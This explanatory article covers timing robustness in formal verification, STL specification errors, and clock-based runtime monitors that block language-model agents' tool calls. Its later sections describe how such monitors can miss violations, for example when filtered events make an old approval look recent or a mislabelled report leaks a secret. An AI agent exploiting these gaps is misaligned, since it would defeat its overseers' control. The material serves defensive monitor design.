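- A fault occurs if the courier passes when y ≥ 2, because the spray has worn off.

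At the start, the courier passed 1 minute ago and the cart has just sprayed, so x = 1 and y = 0. The automaton comes from *Robust Safety of Timed Automata* by De Wulf, Doyen and colleagues. The cart and courier are added for illustration.

With exact clocks, the fault never occurs. The courier passes at most 1 minute after the spray. The next spray comes at least 2 minutes after the previous one, so it comes at least 1 minute after the courier passes. The next round then starts no worse than the first.

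If every comparison can be wrong by up to Δ, the courier may pass up to 2 + Δ minutes after its last pass, and the cart may spray after only 2 − Δ minutes. The longest wait between spray and pass is then 1 + Δ in the first round, 1 + 3Δ in the second and 1 + 5Δ in the third. With Δ = 0.01 minutes, or 0.6 seconds, the fault becomes possible in the 50th round, after about 100 minutes. Halving Δ only doubles the number of rounds before the fault becomes possible.

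Puri had shown that clock drift has the same effect. *Re-verification of a Lip Synchronization Protocol using Robust Reachability* (2010) explains that some states a timed automaton can't reach with exact clocks may be reachable under every positive drift, however small. In this model, each clock advances by between (1 − ε)t and (1 + ε)t during a time t, and different clocks can advance by different amounts. If all the clocks drifted together, the automaton would reach the same locations as with exact clocks, because the whole run would be faster or slower. The problem arises when clocks on separate devices drift differently, or when a device's clock is compared with a physical process such as a drive.

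### Checking an automaton with enlarged guards

Puri's algorithm computes which states remain reachable as clock drift shrinks towards zero. De Wulf and colleagues extend the method to inexact guards. They replace each guard a ≤ x ≤ b with a − Δ ≤ x ≤ b + Δ, let clock rates drift by up to ε, and ask whether any positive Δ and ε keep the automaton out of its bad states. They prove that guard errors alone, drift alone and both together give the same set of reachable states as Δ and ε approach zero. They also supply proofs that Puri had only sketched and correct a false lemma.

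The algorithm searches the region automaton as usual, but whenever the states it has found touch a cycle of regions, it adds the whole cycle. In the spraying example, a wait of exactly 1 minute lies on the edge of the regions for longer waits, so the algorithm adds these regions, which makes the fault reachable. If the spray lasted 3 minutes instead of 2, the system would be safe for every Δ below 1/3. The wait could still grow, but only to slightly over 2 minutes, because the courier has to pass within about 2 minutes of its previous pass.

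The problem is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary reachability, provided that every cycle in the region automaton resets every clock. *Robust Model-Checking of Linear-Time Properties in Timed Automata*, by Bouyer, Markey and Reynier, extends the approach beyond safety to other properties of whole runs, also in PSPACE. However, De Wulf and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical because it builds the region automaton.

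An engineer who knows the size of the guard errors can more simply write the enlarged guards into the model and check it with an ordinary tool. For drift, even this may be unnecessary. Swaminathan, Fränzle and Katoen show that if all guards, invariants and target conditions include their endpoints, the usual zone search already gives the right answer for any finite lifetime. The same is true without a time limit if the devices regularly resynchronise their clocks. But a positive answer means only that some small drift is safe, so the engineer still has to find out how small the drift must be.

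*A Parametric Counterexample Refinement Approach for Robust Timed Specifications* (2012) also defines the opposite operation, which restricts a guard by Δ. Enlarging a restricted guard by the same Δ gives back the original. A designer can therefore program the courier to leave the bay when y ≥ 3.01, so that it stays the full 3 minutes despite an error of 0.01 minutes.

### Why a controller can't act at an exact instant

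The guard y = 3 does not allow such a restriction. A control program repeatedly reads the clock, evaluates the guards and takes an action. If each pass takes 10 milliseconds, the program may read the clock 4 milliseconds before the required instant and then 6 milliseconds after it. A faster processor shortens the gap between readings but can't remove it, and even a reading at exactly the right instant leaves no time to act.

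De Wulf and colleagues describe a platform on which one pass takes at most Δ_L and the clock updates at least every Δ_P. If there is no drift, the enlarged automaton covers everything the program can do as long as

Δ > 3Δ_L + 4Δ_P.

With passes of 10 milliseconds and clock updates every millisecond, the right-hand side is 34 milliseconds. If the model is safe with its guards enlarged by 35 milliseconds, the program is safe on this platform. The test can reject a controller that would work, because it doesn't use the platform's details. Modelling those details can avoid this, but the resulting models tend to be very large.

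The shield from the timed game has this problem because it lets the courier wait until exactly 1 minute after collection. If the shield reacts 34 milliseconds late, it can no longer guarantee delivery by minute 10. Forcing the courier to set off at 0.99 minutes leaves 0.6 seconds to react.

Some models need exact guards. *Controller Synthesis in Timed Büchi Automata* (2024) allows them alongside perturbed timing and characterises the cycles that a controller can still repeat forever.

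### What can happen between two samples

As the first section showed, the courier's charge can fall below 20% between two readings. Suppose two consecutive readings a minute apart are both 21%, and the charge can rise or fall by up to 6 percentage points a minute. The charge could have fallen to 18% in the first half-minute, then returned to 21% at a charger in the second.

A limit on the rate of change makes it possible to rule this out. Let L be the largest possible rate and h the time between samples, and suppose the samples include both ends of the period that the formula covers. Then:

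1. Every moment t is at most h/2 from the nearest sample, at time tₖ.
2. The charge can change by at most L · h/2 in that time, so b(t) ≥ b(tₖ) − Lh/2.
3. If the robustness of the samples is above Lh/2, then b(tₖ) − 20 > Lh/2 at every sample, so b(t) > 20 at every moment.

Here Lh/2 is 3 percentage points, so every reading should be above 23%. Sampling every 10 seconds reduces the margin to half a percentage point. The argument works for any "always" formula over a single inequality, where L is the maximum rate at which that inequality's value can change.

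If the program uses only the smallest reading, the limit can't be lower, because a V-shaped dip between two equal samples below 23% could take the charge under 20%. Using both neighbouring samples, b₀ and b₁, can help, because the charge between them can't fall below (b₀ + b₁)/2 − Lh/2. For readings of 21% and 25%, this bound is exactly 20%, so the requirement holds between them even though the first reading is below 23%.

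Formulas with "eventually" or "until" also need a margin in time. Fainekos and Pappas (2007), in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*, make the formula stricter by shortening each "eventually" interval by one sampling step at each end and lengthening each "always" interval in the same way. If the samples satisfy this stricter formula with a robustness above L times the longest step, the continuous signal satisfies the original one. The step must be less than a third of the formula's shortest interval, and the recording must cover all the times the stricter formula refers to.

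In one example, the signal sin t + sin 2t is sampled every 0.2 time units. The formula requires that whenever the signal is at least 1.5, it falls to −1 or below between π and 2π time units later. The signal changes by at most 3 per time unit, and so by at most 0.6 between samples, which is the required margin. The robustness computed from the samples is 0.7428, which exceeds this margin and proves that the continuous signal satisfies the formula. If the robustness had been 0.5, the result would have been inconclusive, and the signal would have had to be sampled more often.

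The courier's 3-minute stay in the bay requires a sampling step of less than 1 minute, so one sample a minute is too slow. A robot that moves at up to 1 metre per second and satisfies the stricter formula with a robustness of 0.3 metres needs a step below 0.3 seconds.

The planning programs described earlier also check their constraints only at sampled times. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) aims instead to compute trajectories that satisfy the formula at every moment.

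### Errors in the readings

Robustness shows how large an error in the readings can be without changing the verdict. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that the robustness score changes by at most a constant times the largest error at any moment, as long as the functions in the inequalities don't change too steeply. Taking minimums and maximums never amplifies an error. For b ≥ 20, the constant is 1.

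The margins for sensor error and sampling add together. With sensor errors of up to 2 points and a 3-point margin for sampling once a minute, the courier's readings should stay above 20 + 2 + 3 = 25%.

*Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) proves a similar bound for random signals. It holds for almost every individual run if the signals are continuous and the formula's intervals are bounded. If there is a 99% chance that the sensor error stays below 2 points for the whole run, there is at least a 99% chance that the measured robustness is within 2 points of the true value. The 99% has to apply to the whole run because, if each reading had an independent 1% chance of an error of 2 points or more, at least one such error would almost certainly occur in 1,440 readings (one per second for 24 minutes).

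### Forecasts with a calibrated error

An operator may want a warning before a run ends. The intervals from online monitoring cover every possible continuation, so they are often too wide to be useful. A forecast is narrower but can be wrong, so conformal prediction uses the forecaster's errors on past runs to bound its error on a new one.

Suppose a neural network looks at the first 10 minutes of each run and forecasts the final robustness of the battery requirement. The procedure has four steps:

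1. Collect 99 runs that the network has not trained on.
2. For each run, subtract the actual robustness from the forecast. A positive result means that the forecast was too optimistic.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest as the limit C.
4. In a new run, subtract C from the forecast.

With at least 95% probability, the actual robustness is at least the forecast minus C. If C is 4 and the forecast is 6, the lower limit is 2 percentage points above the threshold. For n calibration runs and a permitted error probability δ, the program sets C to the calibration error with rank (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

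The proof relies on symmetry. If the new run comes from the same source as the 99 others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100, so the chance that it is among the 95 smallest is at least 95%. This guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, but a poor network has a larger C and so gives less useful limits.

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) applies conformal prediction to this kind of monitoring. It also cites earlier work that used the method to limit how often a monitor misses a violation.

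The 95% has a narrower meaning than it might seem:

- It is an average over all runs, not only those with a reassuring forecast. If the lower limit is positive in just 10% of runs, and all the errors fall in that group, half of the reassured runs could fail.
- It is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With 99 runs, the true success rate for a particular set typically differs from 95% by about 2 percentage points.
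- It applies to one forecast per run. If the network makes a new forecast every minute, the designer can calibrate the largest error in each run instead.

Most importantly, the guarantee requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs. If an engineer calibrates the network at night, when the corridors are empty, the guarantee doesn't cover daytime traffic. Acting on the forecasts can also make new runs different. If the robot goes to the charger whenever the forecast is low, its runs no longer resemble calibration runs in which it ignored the forecast.

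### Searching for a violation

When the controller is a neural network or the only model is a simulator, a proof is often infeasible. Engineers can instead use falsification, the search for low-robustness runs described earlier. The search program represents each input signal by a few numbers, such as the throttle setting in each 5-second period, and stops when it finds a run with negative robustness or reaches its computation limit.

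An annual competition compares programs that do this. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compared eight tools and random sampling. Each method had ten trials per requirement, usually with up to 1,500 simulations per trial.

One benchmark has a neural controller that holds a magnet at a reference position. Whenever the magnet is too far from the reference, it must return within 2 seconds and stay close for 1 second. The permitted distance is 0.005 + β times the reference value, so a larger β makes violations rarer. The table gives the number of trials, out of ten, that found one with constrained inputs:

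| Method | β = 0.03 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10 | 4 |
| ARIsTEO, which searches a fast approximation of the system | 10 | 1 |
| ForeSee, which searches one part of the formula at a time | 10 | 5 |
| GLLMPro, which asks the language model GPT-5 for inputs | 10 | 10 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo, which uses Bayesian optimization | 10 | 0 |

With β = 0.04, random sampling found violations more often than two of the optimizers did. GLLMPro did best, but its prompts kept the original signal names, so GPT-5 may have benefited from knowing these public benchmarks. The competition's validator did not confirm ARIsTEO's results for the magnet.

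No method found a violation in any reported trial on a steam condenser with a recurrent neural controller. This does not prove that the controller is safe, because these methods can miss violations that exist. In a benchmark without a neural controller, for example, a car's speed has to stay below 120 for 20 seconds. With constrained inputs, random sampling, ARIsTEO and a tool called ATheNA found no violation in ten trials each. CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, found a violation in all ten of its trials, after an average of 31 simulations.

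Random sampling at least lets us put a statistical limit on how often violations occur. If its ten trials on the condenser used all 15,000 simulations, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.02% of inputs drawn the same way cause a violation. The same calculation doesn't work for a guided search, because each input depends on earlier results.

Part-X, one of the algorithms in Ψ-TaLiRo, uses a statistical model of the robustness to estimate what share of the input space violates the requirement. For the condenser with constrained inputs, the upper limit on that share was 0.0027% at 95% confidence. Such limits also need caution, because in a car-following benchmark Part-X found violations in 19 of 20 trials but reported a limit of zero.

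Sampling can also produce false alarms. FalCAuN, another tool in the competition, ignores some of what happens between its sample points. If a condition must hold at least once and does so only between two samples, the tool reports a violation that didn't occur. The validator could not confirm some of FalCAuN's results for this reason.

### Guarantees about the model and about the machine

| Result | What it covers | What to check on the machine |
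|---|---|---|
| Proof with enlarged guards | every run of the model | clock drift, reaction time, and the shortest and longest duration of each action |
| Margin for sampling and sensor errors | every signal within the stated limits | the fastest possible change and the largest sensor error, including during faults |
| Conformal prediction | new runs that resemble the calibration runs | whether the robot, its software or its surroundings have changed |
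| Violation found in a simulator | one run of the simulator | whether the same inputs make the real machine fail |
| No violation found | the inputs that were tried | all other inputs, and the simulator's accuracy |

Conformal prediction can give a guarantee about the deployed robot itself if the calibration runs come from that robot in normal use. If they come from a simulator, the guarantee covers only the simulator. A proof covers every run, however rare, but only while the machine stays within the model's limits.

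The machine can check some of these limits itself. For example, a monitor can time each drive to the bay and report when one takes longer than the 2 minutes that the courier's shield assumes. The robot can then switch to its fallback and tell the customer that the delivery may be late.

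## How are timed specifications written and applied to language-model agents?

A monitor or controller enforces only the formula it receives. If the formula for the courier's stay in the bay permits two short visits instead of one long one, even a perfect monitor will accept them. Someone has to write the correct formula or check one that a program has written. In experiments, both people and programs make many mistakes.

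### How well do people read STL?

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers claiming that people can easily interpret temporal logic, none of which had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors. They then ran an experiment with 62 people, most with little or no knowledge of formal methods.

Each participant saw the starting position in a simple game of capture the flag and an STL specification for the blue team's movements, then judged whether every plan that satisfies the specification wins the game. They could answer yes, no because some permitted plan loses, or no because no plan can satisfy the specification. Each participant judged 30 cases after receiving instructions and practice questions with feedback.

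Participants were right in 45% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "yes" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "yes", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that permitted a losing plan, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety check.

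People who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 who rated themselves as familiar with the field were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The experiment can't show how much training would help, because everyone got the same short introduction. Unfamiliar symbols don't seem to be the main problem, because presenting some specifications as indented English text or decision trees didn't significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred the text.

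The task was harder than reading a formula because participants had to consider every plan it permits. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people trained in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has no time limits, judged whether a single run satisfied a formula. These participants did better, though they too had more trouble recognising runs that violated the formula than runs that satisfied it. The comparison is rough because the two groups differed in training and in the number of possible answers, but it suggests that people may find single runs easier to judge than whole specifications.

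### Translating English into STL

Language models can translate English sentences into formulas. DeepSTL, an early system from 2022, trained a translation network from scratch on about 120,000 pairs of sentences and formulas generated from a grammar. A year later, NL2TL applied large language models to temporal logic. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared newer systems on DeepSTL's data and on its own benchmark, STL-Bench, where 73% of the requirements need a calculation, such as converting 200 knots to metres per second.

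| System | DeepSTL data, exact match | STL-Bench in English, exact match | STL-Bench in English, people judge the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL, a small model trained for the task | 81% (version without tools) | 51% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66% | 26% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 57% | 31% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 22% | |
| KGST, a system from 2025 | 45% | | |
| DeepSTL | 20% | | |

Claude's score on STL-Bench doubled when people judged the formulas by meaning instead of by exact match. The last column covers a random sample of 100 cases, so chance may explain part of the difference, but exact matching also rejects correct formulas that use other signal names or an equivalent structure. ReasonSTL had learned the benchmark's conventions in training. On about 200 requirements that people wrote without the benchmark's templates, the three leading systems scored 54%, 53% and 51%.

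Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, report much higher scores on a different set of 500 requirements, where the best of seven models got 89% right at the first attempt. They then added a feedback loop in which a program translates each formula back into English and the user accepts it or explains what is wrong. In one example, a window blind has to stay closed for the next 5 minutes, but a small model wrote F[0,300] *closed*, which the program restated as "closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". After a correction, the model replaced F with G.

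With up to ten rounds of corrections, the four strongest models got 98.0–99.2% right. The content of the corrections mattered, since one of these models, Qwen3.8-Max, got only 89.9% right when the program just said the formula was wrong and asked for another attempt.

In these tests another language model played the user and judged the resulting formulas. It seems to be a reliable judge, since experts checked 634 formulas it accepted and found 629 correct. Real users accepted a formula in 202 of 280 sessions, but Ye and Yin don't report how many of those formulas were correct. This matters because participants in Siu and colleagues' study tended to approve faulty specifications even when these were written in English.

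Weak models may also fail to use the corrections. In one requirement, which resembled the courier's task, the robot had to stay still for 15 minutes, pick up food in the next 5, deliver it within 2 minutes of pick-up and always move slower than 2 metres per second. A model with 3 billion parameters first read 15 minutes as 15 seconds and left out everything after the first condition. Ten rounds later, it had corrected the first condition but still left out the other three.

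### When a matching formula is still wrong

Exact matching can also accept a formula with the wrong meaning, because the meaning depends on definitions outside the formula. For example, "the robot stays out of the bay until it enters" could be written as ¬*bay* U *bay*. *ReasonSTL* defines "until" to require the left side only before the moment of entry, so an ordinary visit satisfies the formula. *Feedback Makes Perfect* requires the left side to hold at that moment too, so no run satisfies the formula, because the robot would have to be inside and outside the bay at once.

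The formula's meaning also depends on what sets *bay* to true. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) points out that some translation systems assume each proposition already refers to the right thing in the system. If the robot's software sets *bay* to true at the door, a formula that exactly matches the reference can accept a robot that waits outside.

Sometimes the sentence itself has several meanings, and the reference formula captures only one. Consider "wait 3 minutes at the bay within 10 minutes". If the wait has to begin within 10 minutes, the formula is

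F[0,10] G[0,3] (d ≤ 1).

If it has to be over within 10 minutes, the latest start is minute 7:

F[0,7] G[0,3] (d ≤ 1).

Suppose the robot is 5 metres from the bay until minute 8, then half a metre from it until minute 12, and then leaves. The first formula holds with a robustness of 0.5, but the second fails with a robustness of −4 because the robot is still 5 metres away at minute 7. A customer who can't read either formula can probably say whether this robot was late, and the answer shows which formula to use.

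A run in which the robot stays from minute 2 to minute 6 satisfies both formulas, so it doesn't help the customer choose between them. Only runs whose first complete stay begins after minute 7 and no later than minute 10 distinguish the formulas, and a few random runs could easily miss this range. A planning program can search directly for a run that satisfies the first formula and the negation of the second. The sentence also leaves open whether two shorter visits may add up to 3 minutes and whether the 10 minutes start at collection, and one such run doesn't settle these questions. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs next to specifications, but they haven't tested whether this improves accuracy.

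### Rules for agents that call software tools

Many language-model agents act through tools, which are functions the model can call to read a mailbox, change a booking or send money. The log of these calls is a sequence of events, and adding timestamps makes it a timed word. Most rules that researchers enforce on such agents concern only the order of events. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists several systems that use LTL and describes STL as a natural fit for robots.

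*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, one of the most thoroughly tested systems. One of its rules requires a shop's agent to identify the customer before opening an order. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C combines the rule, the log and the new call into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether the call is permitted. If it isn't, the model has to generate another.

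*τ-bench* simulates customer service at a shop and an airline. On its tasks, compliance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. We should expect perfect compliance when a solver blocks every forbidden call. The agents also completed 3 to 5 percentage points more tasks within the rules, which is more informative because it means the blocking didn't make them less useful.

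*LogicGuard* (2025) compares each action of an agent in a simulated household or Minecraft with an automaton. *VIGIL* (2026) uses a solver to check logs of agents that follow packaged instructions, called skills, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) checks an agent's plan before any of it runs. Two other papers come closer to tracking real time. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) counts steps, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses actual durations.

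| System | Time in the rules | Method of checking | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C (Kamath and colleagues) | order only | solver, before each call | 100% compliance in simulated customer service |
| *VIGIL* | order and earlier events | solver, on the log of calls | 95.8% of violations found, 89.6% of alarms correct |
| *LogicGuard* | order only | automaton, for each action | household tasks and mining in Minecraft |
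| AgenticRV (Ferrando) | number of steps | temporal monitor and content check, before each call | all 6 unsafe requests blocked, none of 28 safe ones |
| MonPoly (Kekatos and colleagues) | elapsed time | monitor, on finished logs | three timed rules on hand-written logs |

In Ferrando's main example, an agent may repair a system only if someone approved it within the monitor's last six steps. Steps have no fixed duration, so six may take two seconds or, if a tool waits for a person, two days. The count also depends on which events the monitor receives, so filtering out harmless diagnostic calls makes an old approval look more recent. Ferrando notes that a real-time limit would need timestamps. The six unsafe requests in the table came from a script, and a language model chose the actions in only four short demonstrations.

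Kekatos and colleagues use real durations. One of their rules lets an agent export data only if the user consented within the last 24 hours. Their monitor accepts an export made 12 hours after consent and reports a violation for one made 48 hours after. They wrote the test logs themselves because none of the three collections of recorded agent runs they examined contains real timestamps. The tests therefore show that the monitor handles timed rules correctly, but they don't measure how often it would catch a real agent breaking one.

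The recordings lack other events too, such as approvals. One untimed rule forbids an agent from deleting anything without earlier approval. This rule and four similar ones flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo, a collection of attacks on agents, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals because the user sends only one message, so the rules flag every risky action. In *τ-bench*, where users and agents hold a conversation, the user gives permission before the agent changes any data in 52.5% of runs.

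No published test appears to have measured how well rules about elapsed time are enforced on a working language-model agent. There is some reason to use an external clock instead of the model's own sense of time. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that in an earlier test, TicToc, agents kept failing to notice that their information was too old, even with timestamps.

### An approval that expires after 10 minutes

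Suppose an agent may make a payment only within 10 minutes of a manager's approval, and each approval covers one payment. One clock, x, is enough:

| From | Event | Guard | Reset | To | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no approval | *approve* | none | x | approved | |
| no approval | *pay* | none | none | no approval | block |
| approved | *approve* | none | x | approved | |
| approved | *pay* | x ≤ 10 | none | no approval | allow |
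| approved | *pay* | x > 10 | none | no approval | block |

The manager approves a payment at 14:02, and the agent requests it at 14:13 after looking up two invoices. Clock x reads 11 minutes, so the shield blocks the payment. The manager approves it again at 14:15, the agent repeats the request at 14:19, and the payment goes through because x reads 4. A rule that checks only the order of events, or a limit of six steps, would have allowed the first request.

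The courier's monitor stays in "failed" after a violation, but this automaton has no such location. A blocked payment hasn't happened, so the agent should be able to try again. Ferrando warns that if a monitor stays in a violation state after a blocked attempt, it also blocks later requests that are safe.

When approvals name a payee, each open approval needs its own clock, as the overlapping departures through the gate did in the MTL example. Suppose the manager approves a payment to A at minute 0 and one to B at minute 9, and the agent pays A at minute 12. A's clock reads 12, so the shield blocks the payment, even though the latest approval, for B, is only 3 minutes old. In MonPoly, the designer can write one rule that covers every payee instead of a separate automaton for each.

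The shield should also reset the clock using the approval system's own timestamp, because the model's output is not evidence that the manager has just approved. If the money must leave the account within 10 minutes of approval and the bank needs up to half a minute to send it, the guard should be x ≤ 9.5.

Agent-C's rules have no clocks, but they can call functions that read a tool's data. A developer could write a function that returns whether an approval is still valid. The timing logic would then be in ordinary program code, which the solver does not check.

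### A clock needs an event it can detect

If an agent must send a report within 10 minutes of finishing it, the clock should start when the report is finished, but no tool call reliably marks that moment. The agent may save the file many times, or say it has finished when half the figures are missing.

According to Ferrando, no monitor can judge two histories correctly if they produce the same observations but require different verdicts. For example, a monitor that records only that the agent saved a file can't distinguish a complete report from a half-written one, even with a more precise clock.

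Another language model can read the report and decide whether it is finished. *MENTOR* (2026), a shield for the order of tool calls, uses a model this way to label tasks and tool outputs written in ordinary language. The timing guarantee then depends on the labels. If the labelling model recognises the finished report 3 minutes late, the clock starts 3 minutes late and the monitor accepts a report sent after 12 minutes. In one of Ferrando's tests, the temporal monitor let through a report containing a secret because the report was labelled as containing none. A second monitor, which read the text itself, blocked the report.

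Many agent failures depend on the meaning of text. When Kekatos and colleagues applied their rules to R-Judge, a set of 571 safe and unsafe agent records, the rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved problems such as leaked private information or bad advice, which don't show up in the sequence of calls.

A designer can often replace the vague event with one that software records, such as a reviewer's sign-off. The rule then becomes "send the report within 10 minutes of sign-off", which a single clock can check. This rule no longer limits how long the finished report waits for a reviewer, so the designer may need a second deadline for the review. Similarly, a sensor can detect that the courier robot has put the parcel down, but if the customer must receive it, the *deliver* event should be a scan or a signature.
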